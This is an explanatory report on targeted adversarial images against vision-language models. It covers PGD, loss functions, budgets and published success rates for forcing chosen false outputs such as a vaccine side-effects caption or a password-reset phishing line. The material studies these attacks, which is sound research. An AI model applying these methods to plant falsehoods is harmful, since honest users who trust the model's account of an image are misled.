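# Imperceptible images that make vision-language models state falsehoods chosen by an attacker

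## How does a vision-language model read an image, and what is an adversarial change?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok do this when someone attaches a photograph and asks about it, as do open research models such as LLaVA, OpenFlamingo and Qwen-VL. An adversarial image is a picture that somebody has altered by numerical optimisation so that a model misreads it but a person sees no relevant change. With enough control over the optimisation, the attacker can choose in advance which false statement the model will make.

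LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, captions a photograph of a hospital room "A woman in a hospital bed is being attended to by a nurse." In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) changed the photograph's colour values, each by at most four steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The changed picture still shows the woman, the bed and the nurse, and nothing in it relates to a vaccine, but the model captioned it "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination". The researchers had written that sentence beforehand, and they got the model to produce it for all 25 photographs they tried.

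### From pixels to words

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, which are normally whole numbers from 0 to 255. LLaVA-1.5 works on images of 336 by 336 pixels, which *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) gives as the highest resolution available for the model's vision encoder. The model therefore starts from 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 numbers.

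The vision encoder turns these numbers into features, lists of numbers that represent what the picture contains. LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks (one for images, one for text) that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images until a picture and its matching text received similar features. In LLaVA, CLIP's image network cuts the picture into 576 square patches (24 × 24), each 14 pixels on a side. It converts each patch into a list of numbers and then mixes the lists over many layers, so that the list for a patch of white sheet also carries information about the bed around it. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) calls the finished lists visual tokens. Each token in LLaVA-1.5 has 1,024 numbers, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024).

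These lists differ in length from the word vectors a language model works on, so a connecting layer converts them. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first LLaVA, whose connecting layer was a single matrix multiplication. LLaVA-1.5 replaced it with a small two-layer network. In the version that *X-LLaVA* describes, this network expands each visual token from 1,024 numbers to 5,120, the length of a word vector. OpenFlamingo instead has extra layers inside the language model that look up image features as it processes the text, and BLIP-2 has a separate module called a Q-former. Qwen3-VL, a more recent model, merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token and feeds further image information into several early layers of the language model.

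The language model then writes the answer a piece at a time. It receives the visual tokens and the user's question and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. For a text *y* of *L* tokens and an image *x*, the probability of the whole text is the product of the separate steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(y_L | y₁ … y_(L−1), x)

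The language model works only from the image's features and has no access to the pixels. If the features of a hospital photograph have shifted to match those of another scene, the model writes a fluent and confident description of that scene.

### One encoder, many models

Training a good vision encoder is expensive, so developers reuse existing ones. Liu and colleagues kept CLIP's weights fixed through both stages of LLaVA's training. They adjusted only the connecting layer in the first stage, and both that layer and the language model in the second. OpenFlamingo also uses a fixed CLIP encoder of the same type (ViT-L/14), attached to an unrelated language model. Anyone can download CLIP and study it, and a weakness in it passes into both systems. Schlarmann and colleagues found that images computed to attack either system also badly degraded the other's captions.

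Vision-language models share image encoders to varying degrees. Qwen3-VL uses a different encoder, SigLIP-2, and Qwen2.5-VL has its own. The makers of closed commercial models mostly do not disclose which encoder they use.

### The perturbation budget

Researchers need a rule for how much the attacker may change. The usual one caps the change to each colour value separately. If *x* is the original picture and *x′* the altered one, then for every value *i*

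|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

where ε is the perturbation budget, written as a fraction of the full brightness range. A colour value of 120 may then end up anywhere in the following ranges:

| Budget ε | Largest change per value | Share of the full range | Where a value of 120 may end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1 step | 0.39% | 119 to 121 |
| 4/255 | 4 steps | 1.6% | 116 to 124 |
| 8/255 | 8 steps | 3.1% | 112 to 128 |
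| 16/255 | 16 steps | 6.3% | 104 to 136 |

At a limit of 1/255, the attacker can lower each value by one step, leave it alone, or raise it by one step, where one step is the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image file can hold. The attacker can change as many values as they like. With three options for each of 338,688 values, the number of possible pictures has more than 161,000 digits.

The budget only approximates visibility. The same four steps are easier to spot in a clear sky than in foliage, but the budget treats the two alike. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) adopted it as a natural choice and said that fuller measures of perceived similarity remained to be worked out.

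Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a simple calculation to show why changes this small matter. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of *n* input values, and the weights have average size *m*. An attacker who moves every value by ε, up or down to match the sign of its weight, shifts the score by ε·m·n. With *n* = 338,688 and ε = 1/255, the shift is about 1,328·m, as much as if 1,328 typical values had each changed from black to full brightness. Random noise of the same strength barely shifts the score, because its upward and downward effects mostly cancel. If the weights are of similar size, the typical shift is about 2.3·m, nearly 600 times smaller. A model can therefore handle grainy photographs well and still fail on an adversarial one that looks cleaner.

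Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks of the time, although more complex than a weighted sum, behaved enough like one for the same reasoning to apply. A single step based on that reasoning fooled a range of image classifiers, but making a model produce a particular sentence takes many steps.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard method for finding the change is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker first needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the model is from doing what the attacker wants. For a chosen sentence, the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it. A sentence with a one-in-a-million probability has a loss of 13.8, and a sentence with a probability of one has a loss of zero.

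The gradient of the loss shows, for each colour value in the picture, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. One backward pass through the network computes all 338,688 of these slopes. The attacker uses them to adjust the picture while keeping the network's weights fixed. Developers use the same calculation to train networks, but adjust the weights instead.

Each round of PGD moves every value by a fixed step in the direction that lowers the loss, then pulls back any value that has left the budget:

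x_(t+1) = Π( x_t − α · sign(∇ₓ L) )

Here α is the step size, ∇ₓL is the gradient, and Π is the pulling back, or "projection", that the method is named for. Mądry and colleagues write the formula with a plus sign because their attacker wants to raise the loss on the correct answer. An attacker aiming for a chosen wrong answer uses a minus sign instead, and *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) sets out that version.

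With three invented colour values, a budget of 4/255 and a step of 3/255, two rounds look like this:

| | Value A | Value B | Value C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 | 87 | 203 |
| Gradient, round 1 | +0.8 | −0.02 | +0.3 |
| After round 1 | 117 | 90 | 200 |
| Gradient, round 2 | +0.5 | −0.1 | −0.04 |
| Round 2, before pulling back | 114 | 93 | 203 |
| Round 2, after pulling back | 116 | 91 | 203 |

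In round 1, value A's slope is 40 times as steep as value B's, yet both move by three steps. The attack uses only the sign of each slope because the budget limits each value separately, so changing one value less would not let another change more. In round 2, A and B reach their limits, while C returns to its starting value because its slope changed sign after the rest of the image changed. The attacker recomputes the gradient every round, instead of taking one large step, to account for such sign changes.

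An actual attack runs the same loop over the whole picture, often thousands of times. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, used between 500 and 5,000 rounds of a variant with an adaptive step size. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, used another way to stay inside the budget. They passed the change through a function whose output can never exceed ε, so the change never needs to be pulled back.

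PGD is not guaranteed to find the best possible change. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images and reached nearly the same loss every time, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better. But they tested small classifiers of handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs, while vision-language models are much larger and write whole sentences. When PGD fails on such a model, a harmful change within the budget may still exist.

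### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can inspect

In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong output. Schlarmann and Hein altered images to raise OpenFlamingo's loss on the correct caption. At a budget of 1/255, the model described a herd of grazing horses as a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket, and a plate of Japanese food as the tennis player Serena Williams and her husband at an inauguration. At 4/255, it only repeated the words "spider web" for one picture. A user would probably notice that something had gone wrong.

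A targeted attack aims for one false output chosen by the attacker, such as the vaccination sentence. It is harder, because the chosen text must become more likely than any other, and more dangerous. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar point out that a successful targeted attack yields a coherent alternative description, so a person checking the output finds little in it to suggest manipulation. The target can also be a second picture, in which case the attacker runs PGD on a loss that measures the distance between its features and those of the altered image.

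Attacks also differ in what the attacker can inspect. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it, as anyone can with an openly released model. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. PGD cannot run on a black-box model, so the attacker runs it on an open model, called a surrogate, and hopes that the resulting image transfers, meaning that it also fools the black-box model.

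White-box results can understate how large a change an attack would need in practice. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar acknowledge this about their own work. They fed the altered pictures straight into the model they had optimised against, without testing whether the effect survives compression or rescaling, and they describe the budgets they report as what is needed to replace the content alone. A picture that has to pass through a social network's upload system and then fool an unknown model may need a larger change.

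### Attacker, model and honest user

In the attacks this report covers, an attacker alters a picture and puts it where others will find it, and a user shows it to a model in good faith. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) formalises this as an adversary, a model and an observer. It counts an attack as successful only if the model's response serves the attacker's purpose and the observer notices nothing unusual in the exchange. The attacker controls the image and sometimes the question, but does not need access to the user's side of the conversation.

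Much of the better-known work on adversarial images involves only two parties, the user and the model. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the model to break its safety rules, for instance by giving instructions for a weapon. That user has no reason to hide the change to the image. Schlarmann and Hein note that jailbreak studies from around the same time as theirs allowed changes of 16/255 or more, or set no limit, whereas their own attacks were limited to 1/255 and 4/255 because an honest user would be looking at the image. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not help when the attacker is someone other than the user, because the user's request is harmless and a caption about side effects breaks no rule.

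To find the limits of the threat, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues imagine an attacker who can show the user one picture and the model a completely different one. Even this attacker cannot make the model state every falsehood. If a user asks a model with access to current news "who died today?", no picture of Elon Musk makes his name a reasonable answer. The attacker can convey the same falsehood by also controlling the question. The user sees a headline about the death of a famous billionaire, the model receives what amounts to a photograph of Musk, and the question is "who is it?" The model answers with his name, and the user concludes that Musk has died.

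## How were captioning and question-answering systems deceived before large models?

In 2017, two research groups showed that small changes to a photograph could make a system describe it falsely in words the researchers had chosen. These systems were much smaller and more specialised than LLaVA or Qwen-VL. Some wrote a single short caption, and others answered questions about a picture in a word or two.

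### The older design

Captioning systems of that period joined two networks. The first was a convolutional neural network (CNN), which detects patterns by sliding small filters across an image. Developers usually took a CNN already trained to classify photographs and used the outputs of its inner layers as features. The second was a recurrent neural network (RNN), which wrote the caption one word at a time, carrying a memory from each word to the next.

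Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016) trained the best-known example, *Show and Tell*, to maximise the probability of the correct description of each training photograph. Its CNN reduced each picture to a single list of 2,048 numbers. The RNN received this list once, at the start, in place of a previous word (*Going Beneath the Surface*, 2019). A related system, Show, Attend and Tell, kept a separate list for each part of the picture and, according to the survey *Image Captioning based on Deep Learning Methods* (2019), could focus on different regions as it wrote. Researchers typically trained both systems on Microsoft COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs.

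### Why a sentence is harder to control than a label

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so an attacker only has to push one score above the others. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) explained why this approach does not carry over to captions. If every caption counted as a label, there would be more labels than training images. A vocabulary of 10,000 words, for example, allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word strings. Many captions also mean the same thing, so treating them as rival labels makes little sense.

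Each word also depends on the words before it. If the altered picture makes the RNN begin with "a man" when the attacker wanted "a brown teddy bear", the rest of the sentence continues from "a man". The attacker has to find one set of pixel changes that produces every word of the intended caption.

Chen and colleagues tested whether attacks on classifiers would work on a captioner anyway. They used two standard methods to alter 800 photographs so that the CNN assigned a wrong label, and both methods succeeded every time. They then gave the altered photographs to Show and Tell and counted a success if the caption contained any word from the target label or from broader categories above it. For a target of broccoli, "vegetable" or "food" was enough. Even so, the two methods succeeded on only 22.4% and 34.5% of the photographs, probably because the captioner takes the CNN's internal features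 as input, not its label.

### Show-and-Fool

Chen and colleagues therefore computed gradients through both networks together. Their method, Show-and-Fool, looks for the change δ to a picture *x* that minimises

c · loss(x + δ) + ‖δ‖₂²

The second term is the squared L2 distance, the sum of the squares of all the changes to colour values. Unlike the budget ε, it penalises large changes heavily but doesn't cap any single one. The constant *c* sets the weight given to success relative to distortion. The researchers searched for a suitable *c* for each picture, starting at 1 and multiplying by ten until the attack worked, then narrowing the range. A run of 1,000 optimisation steps took about 38 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

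For a target caption with words S₁ to S_N, one version of the loss is the negative log-probability of the sentence:

loss = − Σₜ log P(Sₜ | x + δ, S₁ … Sₜ₋₁)

At each position, the attacker feeds the RNN the preceding words of the target text, and so can optimise the image for all positions at once. Later attacks on large models used the same token-by-token loss.

The other version works on logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. If zₜ(k) is the score of word *k* at position *t*, the loss is

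loss = Σₜ max{ −κ, max_(k≠Sₜ) zₜ(k) − zₜ(Sₜ) }

Each term compares the target word's score with the highest score among the other words. If "teddy" scores 6.2 and the highest-scoring other word scores 9.0, the term is 2.8, and the optimiser works to reduce it. Once "teddy" leads by more than the margin κ, which was 1 in the main experiments, the term stays at −κ and further optimisation can go towards words that are still behind.

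The researchers tested Show and Tell on 1,000 photographs from COCO's validation set. For each one, the target was the caption the system had given to another photograph, chosen at random. They counted a success only if the new caption matched the target exactly. The logit version of the attack succeeded on 95.8% of the photographs. The system captioned an altered photograph of a stop sign "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed", and described a tennis player as a woman brushing her teeth.

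The average L2 distance was 2.2, with colour values scaled from −1 to 1. Show and Tell's CNN takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so that distance is equivalent to changing every value by about half a step on the 0-to-255 scale, though individual values could change much more.

### The keyword attack

An attacker may not care about the exact sentence as long as it mentions a particular object. Show-and-Fool's second loss asks only that the keywords K₁ to K_M appear somewhere in the caption:

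loss = Σⱼ minₜ max{ −κ, max_(k≠Kⱼ) zₜ(k) − zₜ(Kⱼ) }

For each keyword, the minimum selects the position where that word is closest to being the system's top choice, and the optimiser tries to make it the top choice there. The attack has no target sentence to supply the earlier words, so it starts with the system's caption for the original photograph and replaces it with the current caption every five steps.

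If "dog" and "cat" are the two top candidates for the second word of a caption, both have a low loss, but only one can appear there. Chen and colleagues solved this by assigning a keyword a large penalty at any position where another keyword is already the top candidate, which pushes it to a different position. With the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee", their attack made the system caption a photograph of a cake "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee."

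| Target | Success, logit loss | Average L2 distance | Success, log-probability loss | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole caption | 95.8% | 2.21 | 95.4% | 1.86 |
| One keyword | 97.1% | 1.59 | 99.2% | 1.31 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 2.36 | 96.9% | 2.02 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 2.63 | 95.7% | 2.12 |

The keyword attack let the system write the rest of the sentence, and the result was usually fluent. Forcing a single keyword also required less distortion of the image than forcing a whole caption.

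### Transfer to a second captioner

Chen and colleagues then gave images computed on Show and Tell to Show, Attend and Tell. The two systems often word their captions differently even for an unaltered photograph, so the researchers used similarity scores such as METEOR instead of requiring an exact match. METEOR compares the words of two sentences, allows for synonyms and runs from 0 to 1. The two systems' captions for the same unaltered photographs scored 0.300 against each other, so a transferred caption could hardly be expected to score higher.

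At an average distance of 3.3, the second system's captions still resembled its original captions (0.201) more than the target (0.138). At 4.5 they resembled the target more, and at 21.8 the scores were 0.110 for the original and 0.232 for the target. Chen and colleagues called the images highly transferable, but the best result took about ten times the distortion of the main experiment, equivalent to roughly five steps on every colour value. The conditions also favoured transfer, since both systems used the same CNN design and the same training photographs. The researchers also fooled a third captioner, NeuralTalk2, at a reported distance of 38, or roughly nine steps on every colour value. They took the transfers as a sign that the choice of CNN and RNN makes little difference to robustness.

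### False answers and false region captions

In the other 2017 study, *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, Xu, Chen and colleagues tested whether more elaborate systems would resist attack. They attacked two systems for visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a question about a picture. MCB, which won a VQA competition in 2016, used one fixed network, while N2NMN assembled a different network from modules for each question. Such systems typically chose from about 3,000 common answers, so attacking them was more like attacking a classifier than forcing a captioning system to produce a particular sentence.

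The researchers had full access to both systems. Their attack raised the probability of the target answer, lowered that of any other answer that currently ranked first, and penalised distortion only above a root-mean-square change of 20 on the 0-to-255 scale. The average change was below 10, which is still large by later standards, since a budget of 4/255 keeps the average at or below 4.

The attack succeeded in all 100 hand-picked cases, in which both systems had first answered correctly and the target answer was plausible but false. On 30,000 combinations of five photographs and 6,000 question-answer pairs, it succeeded about 94% to 96% of the time. The attack also shifted the systems' attention maps, which show the image regions they weigh most heavily. For a question about traffic signs, both systems' attention moved from a stop sign to a nearby street sign, and they answered "one way".

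The choice of photograph hardly mattered. Xu, Chen and colleagues tried ten question-answer pairs on 5,000 photographs, and for each system nine pairs worked on every photograph while the tenth worked on none. When they paired questions with answers of the wrong type, such as a colour for a "how many" question, success fell to 7.8% on MCB and 4.6% on N2NMN. None of the methods they tried made MCB answer "partly" to "What animal is next to the man?" The systems had learned which answers suit which questions, and changing the picture rarely overrode that. This limit does little to protect users, because an attacker will normally want a believable answer.

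Of the 100 images computed on MCB, 79 also fooled N2NMN, and 60 of those computed on N2NMN fooled MCB. The researchers attributed this to both systems taking their image features from the same pretrained CNN, ResNet-152. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo later both used CLIP in much the same way.

The study's third victim, DenseCap, finds many regions in a picture and captions each one. The researchers left the regions unchanged and aimed for the same false caption in each, so the system correctly located several plates but called each "a window on a building". They reported success on 99.65% of 5,000 image-caption pairs in one test and 97.24% in another. The criterion for success was lenient: at least one of the top five captions had to score above 0.15 on METEOR. In an example of this leniency from a later paper on captioning attacks, "a dog that is laying down on ground" passes as a match for a caption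 about a black and white dog sitting next to a bottle. In the first DenseCap test, the top caption exactly matched the target more than half the time for three of the five target captions.

### Exact words in chosen positions

*Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning with Latent Variables* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presents two methods for altering an image so that its caption contains chosen words at chosen positions, with the other words left open. An attacker might require the third word to be "dog" and accept anything elsewhere. The probability of such a partial caption is the sum of the probabilities of all the captions that fit it, and there are far too many to compute. One method keeps only the three most likely words for each gap and alternates between estimating the missing words and adjusting the image. The other adjusts the image to make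 the highest-scoring caption that fits the pattern score above the highest-scoring one that does not.

The tests used 1,000 COCO photographs with five target captions each. Against the captioning model Show, Attend and Tell, the first method produced the exact target caption in 99.26% of the 5,000 cases. When three words of the caption were left unspecified, its success rate fell to 56%, because unpredictable words in the gaps disturbed the fixed words after them. The second method succeeded in 75% of these cases.

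Changing the weight on distortion showed how much success depended on the size of the change. The distances below are averages for whole captions under the first method, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1:

| Weight on distortion | Average L2 distance | Exact captions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.28 | 99.3% |
| 1 | 1.69 | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 41.3% |
| 100 | 0.27 | 1.2% |

Show and Tell was much harder to control, with 44% and 49% success for the two methods. Xu, Wu and colleagues attributed this to its RNN, which receives the image features only at the start, so the picture can affect later words only through the earlier ones. Success fell with each position in the sentence. When they reran Show-and-Fool on Show and Tell with a fixed weight on distortion, its two versions reached 52% and 66%, well below the original 95.8%. Chen and colleagues had searched for the best weight for each picture,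 which probably explains much of the difference.

### Attacking the image network alone

All of these captioning attacks needed the text network's weights, but *Mimic and Fool* (Chaturvedi and Garain, 2019) did not. The attack started from a blank image and optimised it until the CNN gave it the same features as a chosen photograph, so the captioner could not distinguish the two. Show and Tell gave both images the identical caption in 74.0% of cases, and Show, Attend and Tell in 81.0%. The question-answering model N2NMN gave the same answer for both images on 87.1% of questions. One image could work for several questions because the attack did not use the question. The images were visibly noisy, though, so a person would not have mistaken them for ordinary photographs. The paper also offers a variant that starts from a real photograph and changes it only slightly.

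Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, applied the idea to ordinary source photographs. They trained a generator network to produce a perturbation that moves the source's internal CNN features towards those of a target picture. The attack used knowledge of the CNN but none of the text network. On Show and Tell, the resulting caption exactly matched the target picture's caption in 31.9% of cases at the smallest perturbation setting and 64.1% at the largest. On Show, Attend and Tell, the rates were 39.3% and 66.7%. When matches were judged by a lenient METEOR threshold of 0.15 instead, the 64.1% for Show and Tell rose to 90.1%.

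### What remained open in 2021

Before large models, researchers had shown that an attacker with the right access could choose a system's whole caption, a keyword in it or its answer to a question. Attention, region-finding and networks assembled for each question had not prevented this. But the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) still described attacks on captioning as less popular than those on other vision tasks. Researchers had also obtained their results under conditions that large models would change.

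The attackers had the weights of the whole system or at least of its CNN. Images made to deceive one research system had also deceived a few others, but several of these systems shared an image network design, and the captioning transfers had needed much larger changes to the image. These results were little evidence of whether such images would deceive a commercial system of unknown design. The captions were also short, often about ten words, and the later words in Show and Tell's captions had proved harder to control. Nobody knew whether an attack could make a model maintain a false account over several sentences.

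Narrow training data also limited the sentences an attacker could make a captioner produce. Chen and colleagues used the system's own captions as targets because a captioner trained without passive sentences cannot write one. Xu, Wu and colleagues tested a few unfamiliar forms on three captioners. Only Show, Attend and Tell could produce passive sentences, and none could produce a relative clause. An attacker could therefore make a captioner describe a stop sign as a teddy bear but might be unable to make it write a false news report. A model trained on far more text can write almost any sentence, which removes this obstacle, though its greater knowledge might also have made it harder to mislead. Schlarmann and Hein investigated this in 2023 by attacking OpenFlamingo with target sentences unlike any COCO caption.

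## How can an image force one exact false sentence?

An attacker who has a model's weights can compute the probability that the model will give any particular sentence as its answer about a picture. In output matching, the attacker changes the picture until that probability is high enough for the model to write the sentence. Schlarmann and Hein used this method on OpenFlamingo in 2023, with nearly the same loss function that Chen and colleagues had used on a captioning system in 2017.

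### The loss

Suppose the attacker wants the text ŷ as the answer to a prompt *t* about a picture *x*. The objective, as Schlarmann and Hein (2026) set it out in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, amounts to finding the altered picture *x′* that minimises

L(x′) = − Σₖ log p(ŷₖ | t, ŷ₁ … ŷₖ₋₁, x′), with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value *i*

The formula has one term for each target token. Each term measures the probability the model assigns to that token, given the prompt, the earlier target tokens and the altered picture. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities but avoids products so small that a computer rounds them to zero. Unlike the older captioning loss, the formula conditions on the prompt and sets a fixed limit on distortion instead of penalizing it.

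As in the older attack, the attacker supplies the target sentence's earlier tokens, so a single pass through the model gives the probability of every token in the sentence. The attacker then uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to raise those probabilities by changing the image's pixels within a small limit.

The numbers in this toy example are all invented. A model is given a picture of an open bridge and asked what the picture shows. The attacker wants the model to answer "Bridge is closed". Each word counts as one token.

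| | "Bridge" | "is", after "Bridge" | "closed", after "Bridge is" | Whole sentence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.000006 | 12.0 |
| Partway through | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.021 | 3.9 |
| At the end | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Partway through, the sentence is 3,500 times as probable as it was at the start, but the attack would still fail. The model would write "Bridge is" and then probably "open", because "closed" has only a 5% chance. A model that always picks the most probable token writes the full target only when each target token is more probable than every alternative, which a probability above 0.5 guarantees.

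The logarithm steers the optimiser towards raising the probability of the least likely word. Raising the probability of "closed" from 0.001 to 0.002 lowers the loss by 0.69, as much as raising that of "is" from 0.30 to 0.60. To make the model also stop after the sentence, the attacker can add the end-of-answer token to the target.

### Two sentences on OpenFlamingo

Schlarmann and Hein attacked the 9-billion-parameter version of OpenFlamingo, which uses the language model MPT-7B. They used photographs from COCO and prompted the model with only the word "Output:" after the image. They ran 500 steps of APGD, a variant of PGD with an adaptive step size, and counted a success only if the exact target sentence appeared in the model's output.

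OpenFlamingo can also take example images with captions before the picture it must respond to, to show it what kind of answer to give. The researchers tested it with no examples and with four. With four, they altered either the final picture alone or all five images.

| Target sentence | Budget ε | No examples | Four examples, one image altered | Four examples, all five altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
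| "Please reset your password" | 1/255 | 51.66% | 53.20% | 86.00% |
| "Please reset your password" | 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 1/255 | 4.00% | 4.3% | 23.20% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 4/255 | 83.80% | 89.3% | 100% |

Putting four unaltered, correctly captioned examples before the altered image did not protect the model, and the attack's success rate stayed about the same or rose slightly. Altering the examples too gave the attacker five times as many pixels to work with, and at 1/255 it raised success on the vaccination sentence more than fivefold. An attacker who posts a single picture online would rarely control the examples as well, so the columns with one altered image are closer to what an honest user would face.

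BLEU-4, which measures overlap in runs of up to four words on a scale from 0 to 100, also captures partial matches. The vaccination sentence averaged only 10 at 1/255 without examples, so most failures were not close matches. With all five images altered, it averaged 37.5, above the 23.2% rate of exact success, so some of the failed outputs still contained part of the sentence.

Schlarmann and Hein stopped at 500 steps because they could not afford more computation. A smaller test on 100 photographs, at 1/255 and without examples, shows how much this mattered. The last column gives the quality of the model's captions after an untargeted attack with the same number of steps:

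| Steps | Target sentence produced | Caption score (CIDEr), untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 73.88 |
| 10 | 0% | 38.57 |
| 100 | 12% | 19.39 |
| 500 | 56% | 15.72 |
| 1,000 | 69% | 11.31 |
| 5,000 | 83% | 7.49 |

No target sentence is named for these results, but the 56% success rate at 500 steps is close to the rate for the password sentence and far from the 4% for the vaccination sentence. Success was still rising at 5,000 steps, so the 51.66% in the main experiment reflects the researchers' computing budget as well as the model's weakness, and an attacker who ran more steps would do better. The researchers found that extra steps also helped with the vaccination sentence at 1/255, but they gave examples rather than a rate. OpenFlamingo's encoder had no training against such images, unlike the robust encoders that Schlarmann and colleagues built a year later.

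### When any wrong answer will do

An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong output, takes far less work than forcing a chosen sentence. In the test above, the untargeted attack ruined many captions within ten steps, when the targeted attack had not yet succeeded once. Any photograph has countless wrong descriptions, and the untargeted attacker only needs to reach the nearest one.

CIDEr scores a caption by comparing it with several that people wrote for the same photograph, giving more weight to unusual words. The lowest possible score is 0, and the best captioning model of the time scored 155.1 on COCO. To show what a useless caption scores, Schlarmann and Hein shuffled human captions so that they were paired with the wrong photographs, and got an average of 3.01.

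They ran the untargeted attack on 1,000 samples from each of four collections. COCO and Flickr30k test captioning. OK-VQA has questions that need outside knowledge, and VizWiz has questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. The results without example images, after 500 steps, were:

| Collection | Measure | Unaltered | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | CIDEr | 84.01 | 9.59 | 1.69 |
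| Flickr30k | CIDEr | 59.57 | 7.45 | 1.17 |
| OK-VQA | Accuracy | 34.72% | 1.92% | 1.14% |
| VizWiz | Accuracy | 17.94% | 3.05% | 2.06% |

At 4/255, the COCO captions scored lower than the shuffled ones. The VizWiz figures are harder to interpret, because OpenFlamingo answered most of those questions wrongly even without an attack. Still, a change of one step per colour value (1/255) removed more than four-fifths of its accuracy. Four example images raised its accuracy on unaltered pictures to 23.61%, but at 1/255 it fell to 4.68% with one image altered and 2.74% with all five altered. On COCO, the examples raised the score under attack only from 9.59 to about 11.

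The researchers then kept only the largest 60% of the changes in each altered picture and undid the rest. The COCO score recovered to just 24.99 at 1/255 and 3.65 at 4/255. For the password sentence, 60% of the changes were still enough for a strong attack at 4/255, but the attack needed more of them at 1/255. Few changes can be undone, it seems, when an attack must force an exact sentence within such a small limit.

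### Why longer and less likely sentences cost more

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, first tried ordinary PGD on LLaVA with random pairs of prompts and images, but it failed to produce the chosen text. They thought it failed because each optimisation step is only approximate in a chain of conditional probabilities, and because PGD interrupts the search when it pulls values back at the edge of the budget. They replaced PGD with Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients, and used a smooth function to keep each value within the budget.

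The attack made LLaVA, Phi3, Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL all describe a photograph of a data centre as "A lonely teddy bear and toy car rest on an empty subway seat". Across five prompts, ten images and ten targets, success averaged about 90% over the four models. This figure is weaker evidence than the OpenFlamingo ones. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the target had manipulated the answer instead of requiring an exact match. They used perturbation budgets from 4/255 to 16/255 in the study but did not report the budget for this experiment. The published rates for Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL are also identical on four of the five prompts, which may be a copying error.

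Wang and colleagues found that the attack gets harder as the target gets longer. Part of the reason is that a single wrong token spoils an exact match. If we assume for simplicity that each target token independently has a 95% chance of ranking above every alternative, a four-token sentence succeeds 81% of the time, an eight-token one 66% and a twenty-token one 36%.

In practice, one set of pixel changes has to make every token in the sentence likely, so the tokens are not independent. A change that makes "suffers" more likely may make "vaccination" less likely five words later. A tighter limit on pixel changes gives the attacker fewer ways to resolve such conflicts, which fits the gap between 4% and 83.8% for the vaccination sentence.

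Likelihood matters as well as length. If a word is very improbable given the picture, the attacker has to use some of the perturbation budget to make it more probable than the alternatives. Other words need almost none of the budget. After "severe side", any competent language model gives "effects" a high probability whatever the picture shows. The difficulty of a sentence should therefore depend more on how many surprising words it contains than on its total length. The two sentences on OpenFlamingo cannot show whether length or likelihood matters more, because the vaccination sentence is twice as long as the password sentence and also differs from it in content.

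*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) measures how much text an attacker can force by directly setting activations, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a language model. The maximum length grew in proportion to the number of tokens the attacker controlled, and controlling a single token's activations could force up to about 100 tokens of output. By that measure, LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens are more than enough to force an eight-word lie. But an attacker who edits a picture can change those tokens only through the encoder and within the pixel budget, so the pixel budget is probably a tighter limit than the number of tokens.

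### Why the image is tied to its prompt

The loss includes only one prompt, so the image is not optimized to work with any other. In OpenFlamingo, the text determines which image features the language model uses, so a different question extracts different information from the same altered picture. The question also changes which answers are likely. "Please reset your password" is an unlikely reply to a request for a caption and an even less likely reply to "What colour is the car?", and the pixel changes were only large enough to produce it in response to the caption request.

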